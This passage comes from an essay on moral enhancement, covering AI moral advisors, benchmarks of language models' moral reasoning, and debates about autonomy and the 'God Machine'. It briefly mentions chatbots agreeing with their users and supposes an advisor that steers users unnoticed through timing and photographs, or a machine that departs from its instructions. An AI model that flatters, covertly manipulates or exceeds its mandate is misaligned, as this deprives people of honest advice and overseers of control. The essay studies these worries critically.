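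She still has to want to give the money and then give it. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that emotions link moral judgement to action, and that people without the right emotions fail to do what they know they should. They suggest adding sensors that warn users about their condition, such as contact lenses that measure blood glucose, because one study linked low glucose to aggression between spouses. A hungry winner might be told to eat before she decides, which could prevent a bad decision but would not make her care more about malaria.

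They also consider what happens when the user dislikes the advice. They imagine somebody who wants to be altruistic in the utilitarian way, and whose advisor keeps telling him to give most of his income to charity. He might come to agree, compromise by giving a third instead of a half, or decide that utilitarianism demands too much and change his principles. Philosophers call the result of such adjustments reflective equilibrium. It is narrow if a person only makes her principles and judgements fit together within one moral outlook, and wide if she also compares that outlook with others.

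A winner whose advisor told her to give the whole £97 would have the same options. If she gave £32 instead, she might have discovered that her principle was too strict, or she might just want the money. The advisor could not tell which, and she might not know either.

Volkman and Gabriels think that designs of this kind face a dilemma. If the advisor merely applies the user's values, it can't improve her much. A winner who tells it to put her own interests first will be advised to keep the £97, and will probably get some useful figures about washing machines. But if the programmers add their own moral views, a user who disagrees must either ignore the system or obey it, and if she obeys, it becomes a system that decides for people.

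The dilemma is real but less restrictive than it looks. Many people fail to live up to decent values they already hold, and an advisor could help them act on those values without adding new ones. Programmers can also build in a moral view and let the advisor argue for it. The philosopher Michał Klincewicz has proposed an advisor that tries to persuade its users, who would be free to reject its arguments.

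### Questions in place of answers

Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a Socratic advisor in 2020 that asks questions and tests reasons but does not recommend an answer. According to Landes and colleagues, it would supply facts, point out vague or shifting uses of moral words, show where the user's arguments are inconsistent, detect her biases, and advise her on how to carry out whatever she decides. Lara and Deckers's sample questions include "Why do you think this is the best reason?" and "Are you aware that both assertions are contradictory?"

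The winner might first say that she will keep the money because charity begins at home. The advisor could ask whom she counts as at home, and whether any of them needs the £97. She might answer that she earns less than her friends. It could then ask why she is comparing herself with her friends and not with the families who would get the mosquito nets. If she decided to give £40, it might suggest paying before she closed the conversation. If she still wanted to keep everything, it would not tell her that she was wrong.

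This design requires far more from the user than a list of values. The user has to spend time on the conversation, answer honestly and put up with being contradicted. Berber doubts that many people would persist, and thinks the advisor closely resembles ordinary moral education, whose slowness was one reason for seeking new methods. The questions might also lead to no action, so that the winner understands the problem much better but still has £97 in her account. Lara hopes users will gradually learn to decide better without help, and Lara and Deckers think the advisor would increase users' autonomy.

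Volkman and Gabriels like the conversation but object to its neutrality. They point out that the real Socrates had opinions and was "a philosopher, not a neutral librarian." They would give the user several AI mentors, each trained in a different tradition, that would argue with her and with one another. A Stoic mentor might ask why she thinks the washing machine would make her happy, a Confucian one might ask what she owes her parents, and a utilitarian one would probably tell her to give most of the money away. Developers could add mentors one at a time. Volkman and Gabriels cite an early experiment in which researchers trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and experts on Dennett often mistook its output for his writing.

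Volkman and Gabriels would judge success as a philosophy teacher does, by the "clarity, cogency, profundity, and sensitivity" of the user's part in the conversation. By that measure, a winner who discussed global poverty brilliantly and then kept the £97 would score highly. This is a strange standard for moral enhancement unless better discussion usually leads to better conduct, and they offer no evidence that it does.

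Berber also worries that so many viewpoints could leave users indecisive or convinced that no answer is better than another. Volkman and Gabriels accept that their system would make moral improvement harder, but reply that making things harder is a philosopher's proper job. However, the winner could avoid that difficulty by listening only to whichever mentor let her keep the money.

Giubilini and others have since proposed iSAGE, which would be a language model adjusted to one person's views and past decisions. It might remind a user that she kept all of her last bonus and told a friend she regretted it. Like the Socratic advisor, it is meant to prompt her to think, but it would need a great deal of private information about her.

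### Telling and showing

Landes and colleagues offer a general argument for preferring the advisors that ask questions. In their opening example, Sonja and Rahij are thinking of going for a walk when Rahij notices rain. He can tell Sonja, who will take his word for it, or he can point at the window and let her see for herself. She learns the same thing either way, but in the first case her knowledge depends on Rahij. Landes and colleagues call the first kind of learning deference and the second inspiration. They argue that moral advisors should be "inspiration machines" and not "authority machines".

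Their first reason is that people who defer can accept a conclusion without understanding it. A winner who gives £40 because the advisor said so still doesn't know what to do when she gets a £300 tax refund. They also draw on the philosopher Iskra Fileva, who argues that everyone has a duty to contribute their own reasoning to a community's moral life, so people who merely defer free-ride on the thinking of others. Their last reason is that virtue takes practice, like playing a musical instrument.

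Another advantage of inspiration is that the speaker doesn't have to know anything. Suppose Rahij often jokes that Sonja, a biologist, has messed up the statistics in her latest paper. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake. A language model could be useful in the same way even if it had no moral knowledge. But Sonja would normally laugh and forget the joke, so users have to take an advisor seriously enough to think about what it says, without simply obeying it.

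Asking questions does not guarantee that the user will think. Landes and colleagues note that "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" is really an instruction, while a plain statement can make someone think. So the difference between the two kinds of machine depends partly on how people treat them. A tired winner who wants to go to bed may treat any advisor as an authority.

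The argument is convincing about understanding but weaker about motives. Landes and colleagues define moral enhancement as an improvement in people's moral motivation, but most of their case shows only that people who work things out for themselves understand more. The winner, for example, could fully understand why a child's life matters more than a washing machine and still want the washing machine.

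Deference isn't always a fault. The winner can't inspect mosquito nets in another country, so she has to take somebody's word about what £40 buys. A sensible advisor would state such facts with as much authority as its evidence justified, but would ask her questions about what she owes to strangers. These two roles can't be fully separated, because the choice of which facts to mention can push her towards an answer.

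### Chatbots as moral assistants

Most people who ask an AI system for moral advice use general chatbots, which developers did not design for this role. Richter (2026), in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, contrasts them with cancer-detection systems, which have one job that testers can check. The same person may use a chatbot as a therapist, a companion and a moral advisor, so it is much less clear what a safety test should cover.

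Which of Berber's types a general chatbot fits depends on how someone uses it. If the winner asks it what to do with £97 and follows the answer without thinking, she is using it as a substitutive system. If she explains her values and asks what follows from them, it is value-driven. If she asks it to question her until she has made up her mind, it is value-open. Her wording determines how much of the reasoning she does herself, and she probably won't realize she has made a choice. The chatbot's tendency to agree with its users may also affect how well it works in any of these roles.

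Researchers have recently begun to test how well language models can serve as moral advisors. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) divides moral advice into two reasoning steps. The model must first turn an abstract value into a rule for the situation, then determine whether the consequences of each possible action satisfy that rule. In the winner's case, it might turn loyalty into the rule that she should meet her family's needs before helping strangers, then check whether giving away £60 would break it.

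Their test, AMAeval, has two parts. In the first, models rate ready-made reasoning, and the researchers compare the ratings with those of human judges. In the second, models write their own reasoning, and a smaller trained model marks it. The researchers ran 18 freely available models and combined the results into a score out of 100. Qwen 2.5-32B scored highest with 62.19, followed by Gemma 3-12B with 61.94, and the lowest score was 24.53.

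17 of the 18 models did worse at deriving rules than at applying them when they wrote their own reasoning. Qwen 2.5-32B scored about 70% for deriving and 97% for applying. If this pattern is real, it matters for value-driven advisors, because a user who enters "fairness" relies on the system to work out what fairness requires. But the marking model agreed with human judgements only 75% of the time, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The researchers also left out closed models and models trained to reason at length before answering, which makes the scores a poor guide to the chatbots most people use now.

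*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a larger test, MoReBench, which marks models' reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas against 23,018 criteria written by experts. It reports that MoReBench's creators found that scaling laws did not predict moral reasoning ability. Galatolo and colleagues, by contrast, had found that larger models generally scored higher, although the largest in each family usually did a little worse than the next largest.

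MoReBench concluded that models were still limited at moral reasoning. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) disputes this, reporting that models have substantial moral knowledge and that even some smaller ones perform well when researchers draw it out better. So the result depends partly on how people ask, and the winner is unlikely to ask as carefully as a researcher. *Position* (2026) adds that most existing tests measure whether models reproduce people's values, and reveal much less about whether the models can apply moral principles correctly to a particular case.

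In *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, Wu, Wang and Liu (2026) compared four kinds of advisor by instructing GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and two Chinese models to play each one. The Socratic advisor asked probing questions, the Guardian Angel gave emotional support, the Rational Counsellor weighed costs, benefits and principles, and the Virtue Exemplar combined all three. Each model discussed six dilemmas in each role, such as whether to report fraud at work and risk losing one's job. Raters scored the answers from 1 to 7 on six qualities, including support for the user's autonomy, recognition of emotion and willingness to challenge the user.

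| Advisor | Average rating (1 to 7) | Balance across the six qualities (1 = perfectly even) | Final score (average × balance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socratic | 5.950 | 0.773 | 4.599 |
| Guardian Angel | 5.917 | 0.822 | 4.864 |
| Rational Counsellor | 4.022 | 0.777 | 3.125 |
| Virtue Exemplar | 5.639 | 0.951 | 5.363 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the Virtue Exemplar was the best overall, although the Socratic advisor had the highest average score. The Virtue Exemplar came first because they multiplied the average by a measure of balance. An advisor that is excellent at questioning but only adequate at sympathy therefore scores lower, though some users might prefer it. One researcher scored 80% of the conversations alone. More importantly, no real users took part. The researchers followed a script in which an imaginary user described a problem, resisted the advice and then asked what the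 advisor would do. The scores rate how the answers read, and nobody had to make a decision after reading them.

Kim and Ahn (2026), in *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, built an advisor for moral questions. In 20 steps, it forms an intuitive judgement, works through conflicts between that judgement and relevant principles, and reaches a revised judgement that it can justify. Several language models propose principles and counterarguments. Kim and Ahn ran four versions 500 times each. The versions that used several models scored higher than the simpler ones for giving reasons and for fitting moral norms, but the system's own models did the scoring. Kim and Ahn say that the results don't establish that the advice is morally sound or that it would help anyone.

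They also report that an ordinary language model may judge the same dilemma differently when asked twice. Such a model fails the consistency condition, which Giubilini and Savulescu assumed software would easily meet.

### Whether there is moral expertise to build in

All these tests depend on some moral advice being better than other advice, and some philosophers doubt that any human or machine can be an expert in it. Richter gives several reasons for this doubt. J. L. Mackie argued that there are no objective values, partly because moral codes differ so much between societies and periods. If Mackie is right, there is nothing for a moral expert to know. Sarah McGrath makes the more modest point that when two people disagree about a moral question, each may have no more reason to think the other is mistaken than to think she is mistaken herself. Particularists accept that wise people see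 what a situation requires but deny that anyone could write this wisdom down as rules. Richter adds that engineers have no agreed set of right answers against which to check a moral advisor.

The usual reply starts from a less ambitious idea of expertise, which Peter Singer described in 1972 and which doesn't require the expert to know the final moral truth. Singer imagines wondering whether to eat meat. It would help him to know how much animals suffer, how farmers rear and slaughter them, and how a vegetarian diet affects human health. He would then have to assess these facts, combine them with his moral views and guard against bias. Some people are better at this than others, and Giubilini and Savulescu think software could be better still.

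This reply works for much of what an advisor would do. Even if Mackie was right, the price of a net is still a fact, and the winner still contradicts herself if she says both that distance doesn't matter and that the children are too far away to concern her. An advisor can tell her the price and point out the contradiction without knowing whether she ought to give £40. The particularist's worry is harder to answer, because deciding which facts matter already takes moral judgement. Language models at least don't depend on a fixed list of rules, but that doesn't show they have practical wisdom.

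The objection is therefore most damaging to substitutive systems, which have to give correct answers. A value-driven advisor needs moral expertise mainly for its filters and for interpreting words such as "fairness". A Socratic advisor needs the least, although it still has to choose questions worth asking.

### Whether the user's errors come back

Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) raise a different objection to value-driven advisors, based on psychology, in *Artificial Moral Advisors*. They argue that people do not have the stable values that the design needs, because what they judge to be right varies with the wording of a question, the time available and recent experience. A user is never free of bias, so there is no moment when she can enter her true values. Suppose a lottery winner said before the draw that she would give away half of any prize, and afterwards said a tenth. Designing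 an advisor to hold her to a half would assume that her earlier answer reflected her true values better than her later one.

Even if an advisor had the right values, users would still decide whether to follow its advice. Liu and colleagues expect people to accept the recommendations they like and reject the others, and they cite studies in which people were more willing to act on an AI system's verdicts when the verdicts matched their political and moral views. Users would then be judging the advice with the same biases that the advisor was supposed to correct. A system that learned from its users' choices might do even worse. If the winner ignored every suggestion to give more than £10, the system could learn to suggest £10.

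Giubilini and Savulescu answer that disagreeable advice makes people reflect, and that the filters exclude the worst values. Berber adds that seeing what a value requires in practice can help people understand it, and sometimes reject it, and that they can always change the settings. These replies show that an advisor could correct its user's errors. Whether it usually does so depends on how people respond to unwelcome advice. Liu and colleagues have good reason to be pessimistic, since nothing in the design gives the user an incentive to listen.

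Liu and colleagues also use an old sceptical puzzle, the problem of the criterion. They argue that to recognise good moral advice, the winner must already know what it is, and so she hardly needs an advisor. This argument is too strong, because it would make advice from friends, teachers and books equally pointless. People often recognise a good reason that they would never have thought of. For example, someone may not notice that she is comparing her income only with her friends' incomes, but see the problem at once when somebody mentions it.

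Liu and colleagues' point about unstable values counts less against a Socratic advisor, which could show the winner both of her answers and ask what had changed. They suggest that this kind of design may be better for developing virtue. But selective listening remains a problem, since a person can dismiss a question as easily as a recommendation.

They see more hope for value-driven advisors in hospitals, where doctors already share four principles: respecting patients' autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and acting justly. Hospitals also have trained ethicists who could help design the system, and doctors often have to decide quickly. The record so far is discouraging, however. Giubilini and Savulescu had pointed to IBM's Watson, which suggested diagnoses and treatments, as an example of the technology they had in mind. Liu and colleagues report that it gave "unsafe and incorrect" advice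 about cancer treatment and that IBM shelved the project in 2020. Watson ranked treatments only by how long patients would survive without disease, so it could not account for anything else a patient cared about.

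## Autonomy and the freedom to do wrong

Even a drug that reliably made people kinder, or an advisor that always gave them excellent advice, might reduce their autonomy, meaning their ability to govern their choices by their own reasons and values. Critics have made this objection to moral bioenhancement since at least 2011 and have more recently extended it to AI advisors. The dispute is hard to follow because the two sides often mean different things by autonomy.

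### Three meanings of autonomy

Berber distinguishes three senses of autonomy. The first is freedom from coercion. If a court forces a man to take a drug and he then behaves well, it is hard to call the good behaviour his own. The second is the ability to choose wrongly, which Harris calls the freedom to fall. The third is self-direction, or acting on one's own values. Self-direction excludes manipulation but not help, since a person can rely on a doctor, a friend or a piece of software and still run her own life, as long as she keeps the capacity to do so.

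People can have one kind of autonomy without the others. A shopkeeper who pays a gangster for "protection" acts under coercion, but he could refuse, and he knows what he values. A woman raised so strictly that she could not bring herself to rob a friend is unable to choose that wrong, yet few people would say that somebody else controls her life. A man may join a cult without any threats and with every option open. After months of flattery and too little sleep, he may hold values that are hardly his own.

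Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, further divides self-direction into two requirements, endorsing one's values after some thought and having the resolve and self-control to act on them. A drug for impulsiveness could therefore support the second part of a person's autonomy even if it did nothing for the first.

### The freedom to fall

Harris takes his phrase from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made human beings able to stand but free to fall. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris calls the ability to stand "worthless, literally morally bankrupt" without the freedom to fall. Together with his later replies to Persson and Savulescu, the argument goes roughly like this:

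1. Being good means choosing the good for reasons, and not merely happening to do no evil.
2. Nobody can choose the good unless she could also have chosen to do wrong.
3. Treatments that act directly on emotions, without improving a person's beliefs or reasoning, take that possibility away.
4. Losing it is worse than the wrongdoing that the treatments would prevent.
5. So people should not try to improve morality with such treatments.

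The argument does not apply to every drug. Douglas, in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, points out that Harris would accept a drug that reduced xenophobia by improving people's thinking, so that they stopped believing false stereotypes. The argument also applies to some methods that don't involve drugs. Douglas imagines a serial philanderer who avoids a certain bar because he knows what happens there, and who tells his friends he has given it up, so that he would be embarrassed if they saw him in it. He is managing his emotions without correcting any belief, and surely he is allowed to. If Harris agrees, he has to explain why using a drug to do this would be worse.

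Persson and Savulescu accept that being good involves choosing for reasons, but they deny that knowing the reasons is enough. Harris says that someone who feels little sympathy for the world's poor may need help, but that this is not a moral problem, because she only has to know what is right and that she ought to do it. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) reply that people often know this and still don't act. Harris thinks such people need something like Shakespeare's "stiffening the sinews". Persson and Savulescu answer that this can only mean stronger motivation, which is what they are proposing. They also say that sympathy is a response to reasons, such as somebody's suffering, so a drug that clouded a person's awareness of suffering could not enhance sympathy. Douglas adds that even mathematical ability, which is as rational as any, depends partly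 on whether people enjoy doing mathematics. These replies are good because a person can choose for reasons and still need help to want what she has reason to do.

The claim that a free choice requires an alternative is more difficult. Persson and Savulescu reject it with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Suppose a woman has a mechanism in her brain that would force her to decide rightly if she were about to decide wrongly. She thinks a question over and decides to do the right thing for good reasons, so the mechanism never operates. She could not have chosen wrongly, but she reached her decision in exactly the same way as someone without the mechanism.

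Harris compares her to a person in a room who does not know that the door is locked. Persson and Savulescu say that someone who stays in the room because she wants to stays freely, whether or not the door is locked. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris cites John Locke, who used the same example in the seventeenth century and concluded that the man in the room stays voluntarily but is not at liberty to leave. Harris also gives more realistic cases. In one, officials secretly cancel the passport of someone who never tries to travel. In another, a seriously ill woman keeps a lethal dose of painkillers in case her life becomes unbearable, but someone secretly replaces them with sugar pills, and she dies without ever trying to take them. Harris rightly thinks that both people have lost something.

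His examples show that an option can be valuable even if nobody uses it, but they don't show that the ill woman's decision to go on living was not her own. Frankfurt's mechanism takes away an option and leaves the actual decision self-directed, so each side is right about a different kind of autonomy. Whether the woman with the mechanism also deserves credit for her decision is a separate question.

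DeGrazia's account of free action does not mention alternatives. *Moral enhancement and freedom of choice* quotes his three conditions: a person does something because she prefers to, she identifies with that preference, and she does not identify with it mainly because of influences that she would find alienating on careful reflection. The essay disputes his claim that morally enhanced people would meet these conditions, and nothing guarantees that they would. A man might finish a course of tablets, find himself crying over strangers' misfortunes, and feel that his mind was no longer his own. The conditions work better as a test for particular treatments and patients than as a general defence of bioenhancement.

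The weakest part of Harris's argument is the claim that treatment takes away the ability to choose wrongly. Jonathan Pugh, in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, finds Harris ambiguous about whether he means the freedom to do wrong or the freedom to choose it. A prison cell stops a burglar from burgling, but not from planning another burglary. Pugh notes that an intervention that restricted only what people can do might not count as moral enhancement, because Douglas's definition requires their motives to improve.

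The treatments tried so far remove neither freedom. According to *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, stimulation would probably change a person's tendency to make certain moral decisions while leaving the choice to her. Participants in Hu, Moisa and Ruff's experiment still chose the less generous option most of the time under stimulation, and many of the men assigned to sertraline in the ReINVEST trial committed further violent offences. A more effective drug might leave less room for wrongdoing, but it would have to be vastly more effective to make wrongdoing impossible.

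Some treatments could even increase freedom. Douglas describes a judge, James, who knows that feelings he acquired growing up among racists still bias him against African-American defendants. If a drug weakened those feelings, James could still pass a harsh sentence but would be less likely to do so against his better judgement, so it is difficult to see what freedom he would have lost. Douglas concedes that other treatments might reduce freedom, such as one that gave someone an overpowering urge to donate to charity.

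Douglas argues that the freedom to do wrong cannot outweigh everything else, because anyone who sees a murder about to happen should step in, even though this restricts the murderer's freedom. DeGrazia, quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, also warns against exaggerating the value of freedom, because good behaviour matters a great deal however free it is. The same review quotes Bronstein, who asks whether "the goal of moral perfection" is worth the loss of autonomy on a large scale. Moral perfection may not be worth that loss, but reducing the number of murders would be a much more modest goal.

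Harris writes that he would not wish to give up freedom for survival, though he admits he might lack the courage when the time came. This is admirable when applied to one's own survival but much less persuasive when applied to other people's, since a murder victim has no say in whether the murderer's freedom was worth it.

### The God Machine

Persson and Savulescu agree that some interventions would remove the freedom to do wrong, and they have defended an imaginary one, the God Machine. This computer monitors the mind of every person on Earth and can change anyone's thoughts within nanoseconds, without that person noticing. It acts only when someone has just decided, or is about to decide, to do something gravely wrong, such as murder, torture or rape. The would-be murderer then changes his mind or forgets the idea. The machine does not prevent petty theft or tax evasion.

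The machine has these limits because Persson and Savulescu think that interfering with freedom is bad in itself and justified only when it prevents something worse. Harris objects that the machine would stop people from learning from their moral mistakes. They reply that people could still learn from the smaller ones, and that some lessons aren't worth the harm to the victims. They quote Ivan Karamazov, who tells his brother about a couple's cruelty to their small daughter and asks why anyone should need to know good and evil if it takes such suffering.

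Harris compares living under the machine to slavery, and Persson and Savulescu compare it to living under the law. They admit that the machine restricts people more than the law does, because people can break a law. In an earlier paper, which *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* also quotes, they say that if making serious crime impossible is a loss, the absence of victims outweighs it.

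*Enharrisment*, Persson and Savulescu's later reply to Harris, distinguishes moral enhancement, which does not necessarily undermine freedom, from devices that promote moral behaviour by undermining it. They count the God Machine among the devices, but think it might still be justified because freedom has to be balanced against other values such as well-being. They doubt that anyone will ever build one, but ask whether people have good reason for the horror that most of them feel at the idea. Billions of people, they say, are comfortable believing in a God who can read their minds and who, unlike the machine, does not prevent the torture of children.

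Harris thinks the thought experiment shows how far his opponents are from anything that deserves to be called moral enhancement. He argues that such a machine would have to think for itself, and that nobody could rely on it to follow its original instructions. It might conclude that sight and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, and make sure that all future children lacked both. Those children would never know what they had missed, and Harris says that by Persson and Savulescu's reasoning they would be no less free.

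He also asks who would regulate the machine. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review it regularly and decide borderline cases. But the ban on torturing and killing innocent people would be permanent, and if the assembly's members were about to vote to lift it, the machine would change their minds too. Persson and Savulescu defend this by saying that democracies make terrible mistakes, citing Hitler's rise in 1933. But an assembly whose members cannot even decide to change the most important rules has little control over the machine.

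In *Better living through chemistry*, Robert Sparrow raises an objection to the God Machine that applies even if the machine works perfectly. He uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination. Roughly, a person is unfree if somebody else has the power to interfere in her life as they please, even if they never use it. A slave with a kind master who never interferes is still unfree. On this view, even people who never think of hurting anyone would be unfree under the God Machine.

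This explains better than Harris's argument why the God Machine is much more disturbing than Frankfurt's mechanism. Whoever writes the God Machine's list of forbidden acts has power over the people it controls, whereas a freak brain condition gives nobody power over anyone. It also shows that the thought experiment has little to do with most actual proposals. A man who buys tablets at a pharmacy and can throw them away is no more in anyone's power than he was before.

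### Whether enhancement can make people freer

*Moral enhancement increases freedom* (2026), a paper in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, answers the objections of Harris, Pugh, Sparrow and Christoph Bublitz, who is concerned with people's freedom to control their own minds. It aims to prove at least that biomedical moral enhancement harms freedom no more than other forms of moral enhancement do and, more ambitiously, that moral enhancement increases freedom. The paper answers the critics partly on their own terms and partly by appealing to perfectionist freedom. Roughly, perfectionist accounts hold that people become freer more by developing capacities such as reason and self-control than by having more options.

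The modest claim is plausible for treatments that people choose. Parents shape their children's characters for years without asking permission, and nobody thinks this makes the children unfree. The ambitious claim fits Douglas's judge well, and also a man who is ashamed of his temper and takes something to control it.

The claim would be dangerous if a government adopted it, because the government could say it was freeing people by treating them against their will. Perfectionist freedom also does not seem to answer Sparrow, because somebody with excellent judgement and self-control can still be in another person's power.

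### Passive patients and passive users

Lara objects that moral bioenhancement makes people passive recipients of their own improvement, even if they have agreed to it. This objection does not rely on the freedom to fall, and he accepts that having fewer options does not by itself make a person less free. In therapy or adult education, people take part in the change as it happens. They can think about it, keep some of it, reject the rest, or stop going. Lara argues that a treatment that acts directly on the nervous system bypasses all this.

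He adds that sudden changes may not fit a person's understanding of her own life. Some people who have had deep brain stimulation, for which surgeons implant electrodes in the brain, struggle to accept the psychological changes that follow, and some become depressed because they feel alienated from their new selves.

Lara then makes the same complaint about most AI proposals. A system that decides for its users leaves them passive. Other systems would use nudges, which are features of a situation that influence people without removing options. A cafeteria that puts its apples where customers see them first is nudging them. Lara approves of nudges that make people reflect, such as a suggestion to wait before acting. He objects to those that exploit mental shortcuts to push people towards a particular moral view. Software could do this very effectively, because it can learn from a user's past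 behaviour and keep adjusting what she sees. The legal scholar Karen Yeung calls this hypernudging.

Lara thinks advisors that work from the user's own values are better, but still not good enough. Once users have entered their values, they only have to accept or reject the advice. They need not understand how their values led to it, so without the advisor they would probably go on deciding as they did before. Savulescu and Maslen conceded that their advisor might encourage deference more than "deep reflection".

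Lara is right that people can be passive in this way, but taking a drug doesn't always make them passive, and they can be passive in conversation too. Someone who takes sertraline decides every day whether to swallow the tablet, has weeks to notice how she is changing, and can stop if she dislikes it. Most of the men in ReINVEST stopped taking their tablets, which passive recipients would not do. The objection applies much better to genetic changes and to implants that only a surgeon can remove.

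A pill can also leave a person's deliberation intact. Douglas's judge would still have to hear the evidence, apply the law and decide on a sentence. Lara considers cases like this, including a pill imagined by Savulescu and Persson that would give a selfish person a clearer view of other people. He answers that drugs this precise will not be possible in the near future. He may be right, but this is the familiar objection that the available drugs are too imprecise. His original complaint was supposed to apply to any biomedical treatment of the emotions, however precise.

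Advice, on the other hand, can steer a person who thinks she is deciding for herself. Suppose the lottery winner's advisor has learned that she gives more on Friday evenings, and even more after seeing a photograph of a child. On a Friday evening it brings up her £97, shows her a photograph and suggests £60. She argues, settles on £40 and feels that she has thought the matter through. Everything the advisor told her was true, and she was never passive in the ordinary sense. Yet the timing and the photograph may have influenced her choice more than any of her reasons did. Experiments suggest that people underestimate how much a chatbot's moral advice influences them.

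Lara's own design, a Socratic advisor called SocrAI, is supposed to avoid this by being neutral about values. It would only require users to reason well, which Lara thinks includes being able to imagine how other people think and feel. He explicitly excludes wanting to help anyone from this ability, because requiring that would not be neutral, so a skilled torturer could be good at it.

Even SocrAI might use methods that its users did not notice. It might learn, for example, that letting users follow a muddled idea to the end teaches precision better than correcting them at once. Lara sees no problem with this, and good teachers do the same. It is harmless as long as the aim is better reasoning, but users have to trust that it is. Lara also suggests building on IBM's Project Debater, a system designed to argue as persuasively as possible, and accepts that developers would have to redirect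 those skills towards teaching.

### Five cases

The lottery winner's case can illustrate the three meanings of autonomy. No pill exists that would make her care more about distant strangers, but if one did, she might take it by choice, under compulsion, or without knowing. She might instead use one of two kinds of advisor.

| Case | Free from coercion? | Able to choose wrongly? | Acting on her own values? |
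|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pill | Yes, unless refusing would cost her too much | Yes | Probably, if she wanted the change and still endorses it afterwards |
| Compulsory pill | No | Yes | Not at first, though she may come to endorse the change |
| Covert dose | No: nobody threatens her, but she can't refuse | Yes | Doubtful, because she can't assess an influence she doesn't know about |
| Advisor that recommends | Yes | Yes | Depends on whether she understands the reasons and whether it steers her unnoticed |
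| Socratic advisor | Yes | Yes | Most likely, if its questions are not leading ones |

She can still keep the whole £97 in every case, so the best-known objection to moral enhancement barely helps in choosing between these five. The objection would matter only if one of them worked like the God Machine.

A voluntary pill largely respects a person's autonomy if she knows what it does and can stop taking it. But coercion comes in degrees. If a magistrate offers a violent man tablets instead of prison, the man can refuse, but the threat of prison leaves him little freedom to do so.

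Covert moral bioenhancement is in one way worse than the compulsory kind, even though it involves no threats or penalties. If the state forces a woman to take a pill, she at least knows where her new feelings came from, and she can distrust them, complain to a newspaper or vote against the government. If the state doses her secretly, she will probably attribute her generosity to her own good reasons and have no cause to look for another explanation.

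Advisors that make recommendations vary most in how much autonomy they leave the user. One that explains its recommendations to a user who checks the explanations may leave her nearly as self-directed as a Socratic advisor would. One that influences her mainly through timing and photographs is closer to the covert dose, although she could go back and read the conversation. The Socratic advisor has the best claim to respect all three kinds of autonomy, but only for people who will put up with it. Lara admits that it would appeal only to those who already agree, to some extent, that an unexamined life is not worth living, and these are probably not the people who most need moral enhancement.

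### Compulsory and secret programmes

In 2008 Persson and Savulescu wrote that if anyone developed safe moral enhancements, there would be strong reasons to think that "their use should be obligatory". They took this view because they feared mass killing, and a voluntary programme would miss the people it was meant for. The philosopher Vojin Rakić agrees that moral bioenhancement is important but thinks it should be voluntary. Harris says that Persson and Savulescu have since retreated, seemingly without noticing, from ensuring good behaviour to merely improving motivation.

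*Moral Enhancement and Freedom* also argues that compulsion would not achieve its purpose. A treatment that reached everybody but reduced malevolence without eliminating it would still leave some malevolent people, and one might be enough to cause human extinction. It would also do nothing about incompetence. Harris cites the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that a global village will have its global village idiots. This is a strong objection to compulsion as a safeguard against extinction, but a weaker objection to compulsory treatment with a smaller aim, such as reducing assaults, where partial success would still be worth something. However, that smaller benefit would have to justify forcing the treatment on many people who have never assaulted anyone.

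Past uses of brain stimulation give another reason for caution. Douglas recalls the physiologist José Delgado, who once stopped a charging bull a few feet away by stimulating its brain. In 1969 Delgado wrote that such techniques could help create a happier and less cruel human being. Within months other scientists were defending brain stimulation as a way to quell civil rights riots, and some later used it in attempts to "cure" homosexuality. Douglas does not think this record settles the matter, because parents also train children's emotions with rewards and punishments, and that does not usually make the children worse people. Sparrow is more pessimistic. He accepts that moral enhancement might in theory be justified even where it threatened freedom, but he thinks any biomedical technology for shaping behaviour is much more likely to be used for ill than for good.

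The bioethicist Parker Crutchfield argues that if moral bioenhancement should be compulsory, it should also be covert. He treats a compulsory programme as a public health measure, and claims that secrecy would serve liberty, equality and even autonomy better than open compulsion. The claim has some merit, since a secret programme would not have to threaten or punish anyone who refused.

But Harris's passport and sugar pills are good counterexamples, because people can lose a freedom without finding out. Not knowing only means that they can't complain. Secrecy also creates practical problems. People whom the drug made ill, or who already felt too much sympathy to cope, would not know there was a drug to stop taking. Voters could not review the programme either, although Persson and Savulescu allow at least some review even of the God Machine. Eberl and Ajibola think some voluntary bioenhancement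 could respect autonomy, and they want the people who would benefit most to have access to it without secrecy or coercion.

Open, voluntary technologies can also cause political problems, and here drugs may have an advantage over advisors. The philosopher John Danaher distinguishes internal moral enhancement, which changes how a person's brain handles morally important information, from external enhancement, which guides her from outside with signals, recommendations or smart surroundings. He argues that internal enhancement is probably better for the legitimacy of political decisions, and that external systems may already be threatening that legitimacy. The concern is that citizens should take part in public decisions and be able to understand them.

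In a referendum on foreign aid, a voter who has taken a drug that reduces her hostility to foreigners still has to read the arguments and make up her mind. A voter who instead copies her vote from an artificial advisor may be unable to explain it, and whoever runs the advisor could change the votes of all its users at once. Lara and Danaher both worry about technology making people passive, but they disagree about which technology does so.

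Danaher's case is strongest if the drug is voluntary and the advisor gives recommendations that nobody can trace back to reasons. It is much weaker against a Socratic advisor, which might help the voter explain her vote better than she could alone. It also depends on who controls the drug. If a government secretly added it to the water supply before the referendum, every voter could still give reasons for her vote, but the result would be no more legitimate than if they had all followed the same app's advice.

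## Praise, blame and moral achievement

Suppose a man who used to shout at his children stops. He may have spent three years learning to leave the room when he felt angry, taken a tablet every morning, or gone over each bad day with an AI advisor. His children are equally relieved in every case, but many people would admire him most for the three years of practice. Some would also blame him less for continuing to shout if a chatbot had told him that children need a firm hand.

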